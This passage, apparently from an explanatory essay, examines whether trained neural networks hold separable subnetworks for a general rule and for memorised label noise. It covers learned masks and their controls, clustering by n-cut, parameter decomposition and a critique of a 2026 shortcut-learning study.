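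Masks can do this because there are so many of them. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep can take about 61 million bits, which leaves plenty of room to encode what a network would normally learn in its weights. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that if each of S possible subnetworks has a tiny chance q of working, the chance that none works is roughly (1 − q)^S, which shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider and S grows. Consistent with this, accuracy in their experiments was best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible masks is largest, and wider networks did better even when the number of kept weights stayed the same.

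A mask could store noise as well. For 50,000 examples with 20% false labels, recording which labels are false and their values takes about 68,000 bits. A mask over a million weights can store far more. So if a search uses the false labels and finds a mask whose subnetwork reproduces them all, the labels may be stored in the mask rather than in the weights.

Any experiment with a learned mask needs controls that run the same search, with the same labels and the same number of kept weights, on the network's random starting weights and on a copy of the trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer. A network trained only on random labels would be another useful comparison, because its training data contained no rule. Only accuracy above that of the controls counts as evidence about the trained network.

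A test is also more convincing if it restricts the search for the subnetwork. Liu and Lu ranked their network's 1,025 neurons without using labels, then used correct validation answers only to choose where to cut the ranking. Choosing among 1,025 possible cutoffs conveys at most about 10 bits of information from those answers, which could have slightly inflated the result but could hardly have given the network the ability to add.

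### Masks, clusters and weight components

Learned masks can still be useful on trained networks if researchers run these controls. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás et al., 2020) used them to inspect how networks divide up their functions. According to the survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023), the masks in one application identified the weights solely responsible for individual classes. Researchers could use the same approach to look for one mask that makes the network give the true labels of mislabelled examples and another that makes it give the false ones. This could show whether a subnetwork works alone, but the method uses labels to choose the subnetwork.

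Clustering avoids labels altogether. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute values of the weights are the strengths of the links between them. An algorithm divides the neurons into clusters X₁, …, X_k, aiming for a low value of

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i).

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links from cluster i to other clusters, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the link strengths of all its neurons. Each term is the share of a cluster's link strength that goes to other clusters.

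The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers pruned 90% of the weights during training. They divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. Without dropout, all ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies, as did seven of ten on MNIST but only one of ten on CIFAR-10. The differences were small. On Fashion-MNIST, an average of 47% of a cluster's connections led outside it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies.

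All ten networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels were also more clustered than their shuffled copies, and their average n-cut was the same as on Fashion-MNIST. Networks that failed to memorise random data showed little or no extra clustering. Clusters can therefore form when there is no rule to learn, so finding them doesn't show that one cluster holds a rule and another holds noise. To show that, researchers would have to switch off each cluster and measure accuracy on true labels, false labels and new examples. A follow-up paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), uses 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies, but it also measures only the structure of the weights.

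Ordinary training may not produce clear clusters of neurons even when the task splits into completely independent parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A network could have used a separate group of neurons for each function, but ordinary training didn't separate the functions. Adding random noise of constant size to the activations didn't separate them either, but noise that grew with a neuron's activation produced four distinct groups.

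Qian and colleagues explain the difference for a network with one hidden layer, where constant noise acts like weight decay on the output weights and so does not favour keeping signals in separate neurons.

A newer approach divides the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for components that add up to the network's original weights. The method is designed to find simple components and to use as few of them as possible for any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, has the same general aim.

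A successful decomposition of a network trained on some false labels might find a few components that matter for most inputs and many that each matter for a single mislabelled example. Because components can share neurons, the decomposition could reveal a division that switching off neurons would miss. But a method that rewards using few components per input may favour such a division, so researchers should also run it on networks that learned only a rule or only noise. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still challenging to scale beyond toy models.

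Of these tools, only clustering appears to have been tested on networks that memorised arbitrary labels, and those networks had no rule to learn as well. Maini and colleagues' networks with example-tied dropout would be a good first test, because the researchers know which neurons hold the memorised noise. A tool that can't distinguish those neurons from the rest is unlikely to find a similar division in an ordinary network.

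### Four neurons out of 32

The evidence for such a subnetwork in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, May 2026) is much weaker than it appears. The study used Colored-MNIST, in which the network must decide whether a digit is 0–4 or 5–9. In the study's version, 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green. Colour is therefore a shortcut, a feature that usually gives the right answer but doesn't define the class.

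Li and colleagues trained a network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. They then froze everything up to that layer and trained two new output layers, one to predict the digit category and one to predict the colour. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushed most of the new weights to zero. The digit layer used neurons 1, 10 and 27, and the colour layer used neuron 14. They conclude that this validates their hypothesis of separate subnetworks for different features.

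All the labels in this experiment were correct, and colour is a second general pattern, not a set of memorised exceptions. Even a perfect result would therefore show only that two rules can be separated. The five conditions still apply equally well to a digit part and a colour part.

We can't tell whether the three digit neurons are sufficient, because the study gives no accuracy for the new output layers. Even with that figure, those layers are probes, so they would show what information is available but not what the original network used. The selected neurons also depend on all the earlier layers, which Li and colleagues left intact.

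They didn't test for selective damage either. If neuron 14 carries the colour shortcut, removing it from the original network should improve accuracy on red high digits and green low ones. Removing the digit neurons should make the network rely more on colour.

The penalty favours small groups whether or not the other neurons carry the same information, so a group of only four neurons out of 32 doesn't show that the other 28 lack it. Suppose one neuron's activation is 2 for high digits and 0 for low ones, and another's is 1 for high digits and 0 for low ones. To produce a score of 2 for high digits, the output layer can give the first neuron a weight of 1 or the second a weight of 2. The penalty is smaller for the first option, so the group includes only the first neuron, although the second is just as informative.

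It is also unsurprising that the two groups don't overlap. If we pick a group of three neurons and a group of one independently at random from the same 32, the probability that they share no neuron is 29/32, or about 91%.

The study reports neurons from only one network, with no repeat runs, and it used the correct digit and colour labels to select them. So it doesn't establish any of the five conditions. Its mathematical results don't establish them either, because they assume that the network contains disjoint groups of core and shortcut neurons. The missing experiments would take little compute on a network this small.

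### Why the choice of units matters

Even a careful test can give different answers depending on what counts as a part of the network. Sun and Guyon note that modularity has no universally agreed definition. Suppose two neurons both respond to the rule and to a stored error, with activations r + s and r − s, where r is the rule's contribution and s is the error's. Removing either neuron leaves a mixture of the two contributions, but half the sum of the activations is r and half the difference is s. The rule and the error are therefore perfectly separable if the parts are these sums and differences, but not if the parts are individual neurons.

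Liu and Lu's frequency filter and Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit both succeeded with units of this second kind, so neither result shows that whole neurons specialise.

Neurons have a special status in a ReLU network because the activation function acts on each one separately. But searching over neurons gives less freedom than searching over weights. Two layers of 512 neurons are connected by 262,144 weights, so a mask over the weights can hold up to 262,144 bits, while a mask over the neurons of one layer can hold only 512. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) finds a related difference in theory. A sufficiently large random network provably contains a good subnetwork if we can choose individual weights. If we can choose only whole neurons in a network with one hidden layer, the paper guarantees that the subnetwork can compete with the best classifier built on random, untrained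 features.

Researchers have even more freedom when the units are directions. If a layer's activations for different examples are all linearly independent, then for any two-class labelling of those examples, even a random one, some direction in that layer will reproduce it. Researchers should therefore choose their units before they look at the results and allow the same choice of units in their controls. They should also account for any knowledge of the rule that is built into the units. For example, using frequencies as units builds in the knowledge that the rule is periodic.

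Whether a subnetwork counts as small depends on whether its size is measured in neurons or in adjustable numbers. In Liu and Lu's networks for addition modulo 113, each neuron has 339 weights, so a subnetwork of 20 neurons has 6,780. Filtering the network to keep one frequency in each of its 1,025 neurons leaves six adjustable numbers per neuron, or 6,150 in total. The filtered network therefore has slightly fewer adjustable numbers than the 20-neuron subnetwork, although it uses every neuron.
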